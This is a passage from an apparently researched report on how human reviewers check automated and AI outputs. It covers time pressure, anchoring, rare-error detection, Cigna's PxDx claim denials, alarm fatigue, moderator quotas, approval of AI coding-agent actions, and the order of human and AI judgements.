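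The ten-second limit was close to the minimum the task required. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) explain that they first calculated a limit of about seven seconds, based on how long a person needs to think and enter a number. Pilot participants found this too short, so the researchers raised it to ten, the average time of the fastest of them.

Experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the timer, 19 times in 280 estimates (about 7 per cent) in each case. But when they did, their final estimates were further off with the timer, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

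The count can stay the same while the errors grow, because it records only whether an estimate crossed the 25 per cent threshold, not how far past it went. But the evidence for larger errors is weak, because each average comes from only 19 estimates and the errors varied widely (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points). A difference of eight points could easily arise by chance, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI with the timer is better, because it uses almost all of the estimates. The average normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

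As in the puzzle experiment, greater reliance did little harm on average. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 points without the timer and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 points without the timer and 12.2 with it. They were slightly more accurate with the AI and a ten-second timer than alone with no timer.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* also examines confirmation bias, which here means giving more weight to advice that supports one's own mistake. It describes the same number of experts, with the same ages and experience, and the same images and timer, so it is almost certainly another analysis of the same experiment rather than independent confirmation. Among estimates that were more than five points off at both the start and the end, the AI's figure had more influence than the expert's own when the two were within 15 points of each other and shared the same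 error. When they were further apart, the expert's figure had slightly more influence.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it weakened it. They based this on a coefficient that relates the gap between the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate to the gap that remained at the end, which fell from 0.65 without the timer to 0.56 with it. But experts with no confirmation bias would produce the same fall if they always moved 35 per cent of the way towards the AI without the timer and 44 per cent with it. The researchers recognise this problem and check their main result with a second analysis that compares close and distant advice, but they did not repeat it separately for timed and untimed estimates. The fall may therefore show only that experts moved further towards the AI under time pressure, regardless of how close its figure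 was to their first estimate.

### Why some experiments find less reliance

Findings on how time pressure affects reliance are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. They also cite research on consumer prices in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

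The conflict may partly arise because deadlines shorten different stages of the decision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a case before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. Shortening the first period did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and its effect depended on the task. When people had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less.

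This fits the idea that a deadline cuts short people's adjustment from their starting point. When time runs out, people who answered first have moved less far from their own answer towards the AI's, while people who saw the AI's output first have moved less far away from it. Cao and colleagues also found that people generally tended to stick to their first responses. The puzzle experiment shortened both periods in the judgement-first order, and the effects of shortening each may have partly cancelled out, which could explain why overreliance rose less there.

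The pathologists had also given a first estimate, but two weeks earlier. When they returned, they saw the AI's figure along with the image, so their review was closer to the score-first order. The clearest increases in reliance were therefore among people who could see the output from the start.

A deadline can make people rely more on ingrained responses that have nothing to do with AI. Sharma and Seger's (2026) conference poster, *Time Pressure Increases Reliance on Pavlovian Bias during Decision-Making*, reports an experiment in which 98 people learned when to act and when to hold back. They learned successfully when they had more time, but with less time they relied more on ingrained responses, even when these were unhelpful.

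The order of judgement may not explain every study that found less reliance. Reviewers under pressure may also stop checking the output, because checking can take longer than doing the task. Suppose a clerk needs eight seconds to judge a case alone, one second to accept the system's output, and 15 seconds to judge the case and then work out why the system disagrees. With a limit of ten seconds, she can either accept the output unchecked or ignore it and judge the case alone. She will probably accept it if she thinks the system is better than she is, and ignore it if she doesn't. The same deadline could therefore increase reliance in one workplace and reduce it in another, even though reviewers in both have too little time to check the output.

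The puzzle research offers some indirect support for this. In pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues, many people said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. In the main task, participants could use the AI's explanation to confirm quickly that a medicine was acceptable, but they had to work through the other rules to find out whether a better one existed. A hurried participant could check the recommendation, find nothing wrong and still accept the second-best medicine. But the researchers did not vary how long checking took, so the experiment can't show whether checking time caused the extra overreliance.

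The type of task matters too, because extra time helps only if the reviewer can learn something from it. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a person who keeps working will usually get closer to the answer. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance because counting them takes too long for routine work, so a few more seconds may add little. A benefits clerk may learn nothing more from a form after two minutes but could learn a lot from a five-minute phone call to the claimant.

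### Giving extra time to the right cases

If time helps mainly when the system is wrong, an organisation could give its reviewers more time for the outputs most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues have in mind companies whose software checks tens of thousands of invoices a day for fraud and flags more than their experts can examine at length. They propose using the software's own estimate of its confidence. Reviewers would spend the minimum time on high-confidence outputs and the rest on low-confidence ones:

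(share of low-confidence cases × long time) + (share of high-confidence cases × short time) = average time available

If half of a system's outputs are low-confidence and half are high-confidence, reviewers with an average of 17.5 seconds per case could spend 25 seconds on each low-confidence output and 10 on each high-confidence one. This is the best division if more time raises accuracy on low-confidence cases and lowers it on high-confidence ones. More time could lower accuracy on high-confidence cases because a reviewer may use it to find reasons to decide against a system that is usually right.

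The researchers tested the scheme on 479 people, using the same student prediction task. They gave the AI only seven of the ten facts about each student, so the participants had information that the AI lacked. One group worked without AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other groups saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per student. One of these groups had the same time for every student, another had times set at random, and a third had times based on the AI's confidence. The last group had the confidence-based times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

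Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group, but the groups differed widely on low-confidence predictions that were wrong. People without AI got 62 per cent of these cases right. Those who saw the AI's prediction and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5 per cent right, compared with 36 per cent in the groups with equal or random times, so the extra seconds did almost nothing to undo the effect of seeing a wrong prediction. The group that also saw the confidence label got 44 per cent right, clearly better but still far below the people without AI.

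Extra time alone seemed more effective in the first experiment, where people rejected many more of the reversed predictions when they had 25 seconds. The researchers had made those predictions wrong by reversing AI judgements that fitted the facts on the screen. The second experiment used the AI's own mistakes, which may have been harder to recognise.

The label may have helped because it told people where to look for mistakes, or because it explained why they had more time. No group saw the label without also getting the confidence-based times, so the experiment can't separate the label's effect from the effect of the timing. Rastogi and colleagues expected people to follow high-confidence predictions more often when they had only ten seconds. But people who got confidence-based times without the label followed these predictions slightly less often than the groups with equal or random times,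 at 84 per cent compared with 88. The researchers suspect that the AI seemed less reliable than it was because people got long periods only for its weakest predictions.

The scheme also gives reviewers the least time for the system's most confident mistakes. In this experiment, more time might not have helped much, since people working without AI got only 30 per cent of those cases right. In other settings, a reviewer may know something that would expose the mistake, and a system's confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum review time for every case.

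## What happens when reviewers face thousands of cases and few are wrong?

A minimum review time works only if there are enough reviewers to keep to it. In the experiments on time pressure, researchers set the time limits, but at work the time per case depends mostly on the workload. A reviewer who reads files for six hours a day can spend four minutes on each case if she has 90 a day, but only about seven seconds if she has 3,000, even if nobody tells her to hurry.

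Organisations tend to give large numbers of cases to software that is usually right. Reviewers then spend most of the day confirming correct outputs, which makes the occasional wrong one harder to notice.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, employs doctors called medical directors to review claims that it may refuse on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's system let these doctors refuse claims without opening the patient's file. The report relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. Cigna disputes the report's description of the process.

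The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and treatments, along with the conditions for which it would cover each one. After a patient has had a test, the software compares the test code with the diagnosis code. Cigna can pay automatically if the two match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records at this point and signed the denials electronically in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

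According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. At the average speed, that would have taken about 40 hours. Reading each file for four minutes would have taken about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

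The low cost of each denial was central to the system. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the claims were for about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, and it went on to do so. A company presentation had estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing each of those claims in the ordinary way could have cost more than it saved.

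Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, called reviewing each rejection by hand an "administrative hassle" that would require many more medical directors. He also said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, the doctors may have had few errors to catch, but nobody has published how many denials were wrong.

At least one of Cigna's denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified.

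Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and Cigna would learn nothing more about the other 285,000. A small number of successful appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the denials were correct.

### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. It said the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the vast majority of claims reviewed through PxDx are paid automatically, and that declined claims make up less than 1 per cent of Cigna's total claims. Cigna also says that most patients face no extra cost after a PxDx denial, because in-network providers should not bill them for the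 refused service, and that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment.

These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did, but not to how closely doctors examined them. A doctor signing a batch of denials does not see the claims the software has already paid. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm also matters little here. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) rejected that word but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

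In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It also argues that doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies already based on scientific evidence. That is a reasonable defence of using fixed rules for routine claims, but a doctor's signature adds little if the codes and policy settle the outcome. In cases like van Terheyden's, where they don't, the doctor needs time to look at other information.

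The lawsuit began in California in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that in practice PxDx decided. Cigna replied that, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system and so made the decisions. On 31 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Judge Dale Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

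The ruling let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let two of those three continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law. At this stage a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge did not decide how long the doctors spent or what they read. He dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The other three plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx had not processed their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

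One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that by then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were coordinating witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The court has currently scheduled the trial for the end of November 2027.

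### Why willing reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when they seldom find it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If wrong denials were rare, Cigna's doctors would have been more likely to miss them, even if they had been given a minute per claim and had wanted to find every one.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to give up quickly, often before they would have found a tool that was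 there.

Some of those misses may have happened because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again just as they noticed the tool. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), let people correct their previous answer and found that most of the extra misses disappeared. However, Wolfe and other colleagues later found that the effect persisted in harder luggage searches even when people could correct themselves.

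Experts in real workplaces also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Reviewers tested on a set full of errors may therefore catch a much larger share of them than they would on an ordinary day.

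Missing rare errors can even be the result of a sensible policy. Suppose each case gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious the output looks. For right outputs, these impressions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs, the mean is 2 and the spread is the same. She overrides any output whose impression is above a threshold. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and she wants as few mistakes as possible in total, the best threshold is:

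1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs she catches | Right outputs she overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight, effort and skill are the same in every row. When errors are rare, a suspicious-looking output is still probably right, so she needs a much stronger impression that it is wrong before she overrides it. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, she makes the fewest total mistakes by letting through nine in ten of the wrong ones.

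If missing an error is 20 times as bad as overriding a correct output, the reviewer should lower her threshold for overriding so that she catches 58 per cent of the wrong outputs. In 1,000 cases with ten errors, she would catch about six of them and override about 36 correct outputs. An employer who wants her to catch rare errors has to accept those unnecessary overrides or give her evidence that better distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones.

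Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed faint signals, and he described the work in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times in each half-hour, out of about 1,800 movements. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three.

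A claims reviewer's cases stay on the screen until she deals with them, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished at once, so his result applies more directly to someone who supervises a live stream of automated decisions. The low-prevalence effect applies to both jobs and doesn't require a long shift.

### When most alerts are false

Hospital software interrupts staff with warnings, most of which turn out not to matter. A doctor prescribing a drug may see a warning that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. People tend to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many unhelpful ones, which is called alert fatigue. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on drug warnings in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of them.

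These high override rates can be just as uninformative as Cigna's near-automatic acceptance. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged 53 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. About 92 per cent of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely, compared with only 12 per cent for warnings about kidney function. Reviewers who have learned to dismiss one kind of warning may also be dismissing others that deserve attention, although the study could not show that this caused the inappropriate overrides.

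Evidence on nurses gets closer to the cause. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and checked what had set off each bedside alarm. About 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. She may have been tired of alarms or just busier, and an observational study can't fully separate the two.

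In a national survey reported by Marjorie Funk and colleagues in *Attitudes and practices related to clinical alarms* (2014), most of the hospital staff who responded, including nurses, said that nuisance alarms were frequent, disrupted patient care and reduced their trust in alarms. A nurse who responds slowly to an alarm that has been false all morning is making much the same calculation as a reviewer who needs strong evidence before calling a decision wrong. But a real alarm sounds the same as a false one, so the nurse may respond slowly to that too.

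### Moderators with quotas

Content moderators decide whether social media posts break the platform's rules, after software or another user has flagged them. Paul Barrett, in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), reported that Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators reviewed about three million items a day. If all of them had worked every day, each would have had 200 items per shift, or less than two and a half minutes per item even with no breaks.

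*The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton's investigation for The Verge, described a moderator at a contractor in Phoenix who spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. The contractor also had a 95 per cent accuracy target, and auditors measured accuracy by checking a small sample of each moderator's decisions. Moderators therefore had to work quickly and predict what an auditor would decide, which is not always the same as judging the post well.

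Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had acknowledged that its moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that, at Facebook's volume, even this modest error rate meant about 300,000 mistakes a day. The figure doesn't show how many of these more time would have prevented, because some posts are hard to judge under any deadline and the rules change often. A quota also penalises moderators for spending time on the posts that most need attention, because ten minutes on one video leaves less time for the next twenty items.

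### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents that write software ask the user's permission before taking actions that could do damage. This makes the user the reviewer, and a long task can produce dozens of requests.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Like the low override rate among Polish job-centre clerks, this figure can't show whether people are paying attention, because it doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

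Anthropic had already argued in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. More requests can then make an agent less safe, because a user who has approved 50 harmless commands is likely to approve the next one by habit. The company proposed restricting the agent to certain files and network connections, so that it needs permission only for actions outside them. This reduced requests by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt their users less, and fewer requests do not show that people examined the remaining ones more carefully. The argument is consistent with the findings on alarms, but testing it properly would require seeded errors, such as harmful requests planted among harmless ones.

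Many users stop reviewing individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. They no longer have to answer repeated requests, but their job is more like that of Mackworth's volunteers, and they may interrupt the agent only after it has deleted a file.

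## Does it matter whether the reviewer judges before or after seeing the score?

Most of the reviewers described so far saw the system's output before forming their own view. Cigna's doctors started from proposed denials, and the doctor with the sepsis alert knows the score before she reaches the bedside. An organisation could instead have its reviewers judge each case before they see the output. Comparing their own answer with the system's should help them notice its mistakes, but they might also become attached to their answer and ignore good advice. Experiments have found signs of both effects.

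### Forty X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, making 1,320 decisions. An AI that Mars was considering using gave its confidence that each finding was present and put a red triangle next to those at 60 per cent or above.

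Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers before clicking a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then change their answers. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. Between 10 and 13 expert radiologists had already labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it.

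| | Score-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

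The score-first group accepted more of the AI's flags, although the evidence for this is fairly weak (p = 0.07). Only 52 per cent of the flags were right according to the experts' labels, so the score-first group must have accepted at least 19 wrong flags in every 100 flags, and the judgement-first group at least 13.

Findings close to the 60 per cent threshold provide better evidence. A confidence of 61 per cent means almost the same as 59 per cent, and the radiologists could see the percentages, so they had little reason to treat the two differently, but only the first came with a red triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the threshold raised the probability of a radiologist reporting the finding by 0.24 in the score-first group and 0.11 in the judgement-first group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The triangles probably did not cause all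 of the increase in the judgement-first group, because these radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing one.

The order mattered mainly for non-critical findings. Radiologists who saw the score first reported 76 per cent of flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings, but the researchers decided on this analysis only after seeing the main results.

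Overall accuracy is a poor measure of which order was better, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have been right 93 per cent of the time, more often than either group. The table's figures for the clearest findings, those on which experts were least likely to disagree, are more informative. On these, the score-first group did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as would be expected from anchoring. But the four-point difference when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors were two and four points.

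The radiologists who judged first ignored good advice as well as bad. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's output, about 5 per cent of those where they had disagreed with it. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the AI had flagged.

Their reluctance probably made them somewhat less accurate. The radiologists ended up agreeing with the AI on 89 per cent of findings. The AI was right on 94 per cent and the radiologists on 90 per cent. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so when they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. In every 100 findings, they still disagreed on 11, and the AI must have been right on about seven or eight of those and the radiologists on three or four.

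Fogliato and colleagues expected reviewers to take longer if they judged each image before seeing the AI's output, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The group that judged first still rated the AI much lower for helping them work quickly, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. They had already finished with an image when the AI's output appeared, so using it meant revisiting their own judgement.

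Seeing the output early may also have made radiologists more cautious about disagreeing with it. When radiologists who saw the score first reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who judged first. However, some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few people could account for much of the difference.

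With only 19 participants, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. The researchers deliberately chose images on which experts had disagreed, which left more room for the AI to influence people but made the right answers less certain. Radiologists saw one X-ray per dog and no medical history, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The AI was also more accurate than the radiologists. If the reviewers were more accurate than the AI, ignoring it would do less harm and might help.

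### Meals and criminal cases

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they follow an AI, one of which was to have them judge first. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to either answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

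When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the three slower designs combined. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the slower designs but didn't report their results separately, so asking for a judgement first may have had a larger or smaller effect. The slower designs raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient in these meals from 8 to 27 per cent, but 49 per cent of people with no AI picked it.

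Across all the meals, the slower designs did no better than showing the suggestion immediately. Participants chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 33 per cent of the time with the slower designs and 35 per cent with the immediate one. Since they did better with the slower designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, much like the veterinary radiologists. The improvement on wrong suggestions was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, whose share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The other participants' share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

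That experiment combined three designs, so it can't show whether people change their first answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) measured this directly. The task was based on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons that produces a rating for its users to confirm or modify. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI rated it as either low or high, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

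One group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgement first. In the third case, 66 per cent of people who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had.

The advantage of judging first did not last. When reviewers confirmed or modified the AI's wrong rating, only 43 per cent of the judgement-first group gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the score-first group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

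Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, 10 of them in the judgement-first group. There were only three possible answers, so everyone else who got the case wrong must have chosen "medium". In the judgement-first group, 32 of the 74 people did this, apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. In a log of overrides, these people would be recorded as rejecting the AI's rating, although it may have led many of them to abandon a correct answer.

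The second experiment used 260 people and nine cases with clearer evidence. People who judged before seeing the AI's rating were again more accurate. When the witness statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the rating. But when the two groups confirmed or modified the AI's wrong ratings, only about 30 per cent of each group got all three cases right.

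The veterinary radiologists almost never gave up their first answers, while many of these participants did. Professionals may be more confident in their own judgement, but the second step could also explain the difference. The radiologists' own answers stood unless they changed them, whereas Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's answer. Having reviewers judge first may therefore achieve little if the system's output becomes the default at the end.

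An earlier experiment was slightly more favourable to judging first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to assess loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial using a risk score. Agudo and colleagues report that accuracy was highest when participants made a prediction before seeing the score, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. In every version of the task, including this one, participants failed to judge how accurate they or the scores were, and did not rely more on the scores when these were more accurate.

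### Marks on mammograms

The same choice of order arises in breast screening, where computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Radiologists can see the marks either during their first reading or after it. Fewer than 1 per cent of screening mammograms show cancer, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008). Radiologists miss some of these cancers because they don't look in the right place, and others because they see the abnormality but dismiss it.

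Marks that appear after a full reading should help most with cancers the radiologist overlooked, because they prompt her to look again. Marks that appear from the start can also point her to cancers she would have overlooked, but she may then search the unmarked areas less carefully. That would be a serious problem, because the software can miss many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), a test with 120 sets of mammograms, the software marked the right place in only 16 of 31 cancer cases, though these were difficult cases in which an earlier screening had found nothing wrong. It also marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer.

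Nineteen radiologists read these mammograms with and without the software, which marked places for a second look. With the marks, they found 42 per cent of the cancers, compared with 32 per cent without them, but they also recalled 24 per cent of the healthy women for further tests instead of 17 per cent. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

About a quarter of the test cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the trade-off would be much worse there. If the same rates applied to 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, the marks would lead radiologists to find about one more cancer and recall about 69 more healthy women. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (2019), a research review, also reports that adding the software to one radiologist's reading usually finds more cancers but increases recalls.

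It also matters whether radiologists may withdraw findings after seeing the marks or only add them. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* compares these two rules for reading chest X-rays with similar software. When readers could use the marks only to add findings, they detected 69 per cent of the cases with nodules instead of 65 per cent, but correctly cleared 76 per cent of the others instead of 79 per cent. When they could also use the software to dismiss findings, both figures rose by one point. None of these changes was statistically significant, but a reader who may only add findings can correct her misses and not her false alarms.

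Showing marks from the start could save time, since the radiologist would not have to go back over the image. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), average reading time in one group fell from 127 to 104 minutes per set of images when readers had the software. But the figures from all these studies compare reading with and without software, so they don't show how much the order matters.

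### When the reviewer takes the system's ranking as the truth

Software sometimes gives a reviewer several ranked options instead of a single answer. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, use a mathematical model to show how anchoring can make this kind of help worse than no help. In their model, an algorithm ranks a set of options and passes the top few to a person, who picks one. They ask whether the two together choose the best option more often than either would alone.

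The model assumes that there is a true order, from the best option to the worst, and that both the person and the algorithm see it imperfectly. The probability that either of them produces a particular ranking is proportional to:

e^(−φ*d*)

Here *d* is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order, and φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes rankings with many mistakes less likely.

For example, suppose a doctor is choosing among three diagnoses and the system shows her its top two. Suppose also that, for both the doctor and the system, each pair of diagnoses in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely (φ = 0.69). Either of them alone would rank the right diagnosis first 57 per cent of the time, second 29 per cent and third 14 per cent.

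If the doctor ranks the diagnoses independently and uses her ranking to choose between the two on the screen, she picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. The system usually removes a wrong diagnosis, and her own knowledge then helps her choose between the remaining two. Donahue and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm together always do better than either alone when they are equally accurate, they rank the options independently and the algorithm shows exactly two options.

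Now suppose the doctor takes the system's order as the truth. Her own ranking still varies, but it varies around the system's ranking instead of the true one. She picks the system's first choice two times in three and its second choice one time in three, whatever is wrong with the patient. Her chance of picking the right diagnosis is therefore:

(0.57 × 2/3) + (0.29 × 1/3) = 0.48

That is nine points worse than the system alone. She has no independent reason to depart from the system's first choice, and because that choice is right twice as often as the second, her departures lose more correct answers than they gain. Donahue and colleagues prove that a fully anchored person always makes the result worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is, as long as the person has a choice to make. In simulations with partial anchoring, the person and the algorithm together could still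 do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

A doctor who always took the first option would match the system exactly, so the loss depends on her sometimes choosing differently for no good reason. The model also assumes that an unanchored person's ranking stays independent. The participants who abandoned correct verdicts after seeing a wrong rating show that recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee independence.

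Another way to limit anchoring is to leave out the recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. Some saw an AI's prediction with the evidence for it, while others saw the evidence for and against all three options but no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but was also slightly more likely to choose a different answer when the AI was right.

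### Which order suits which task

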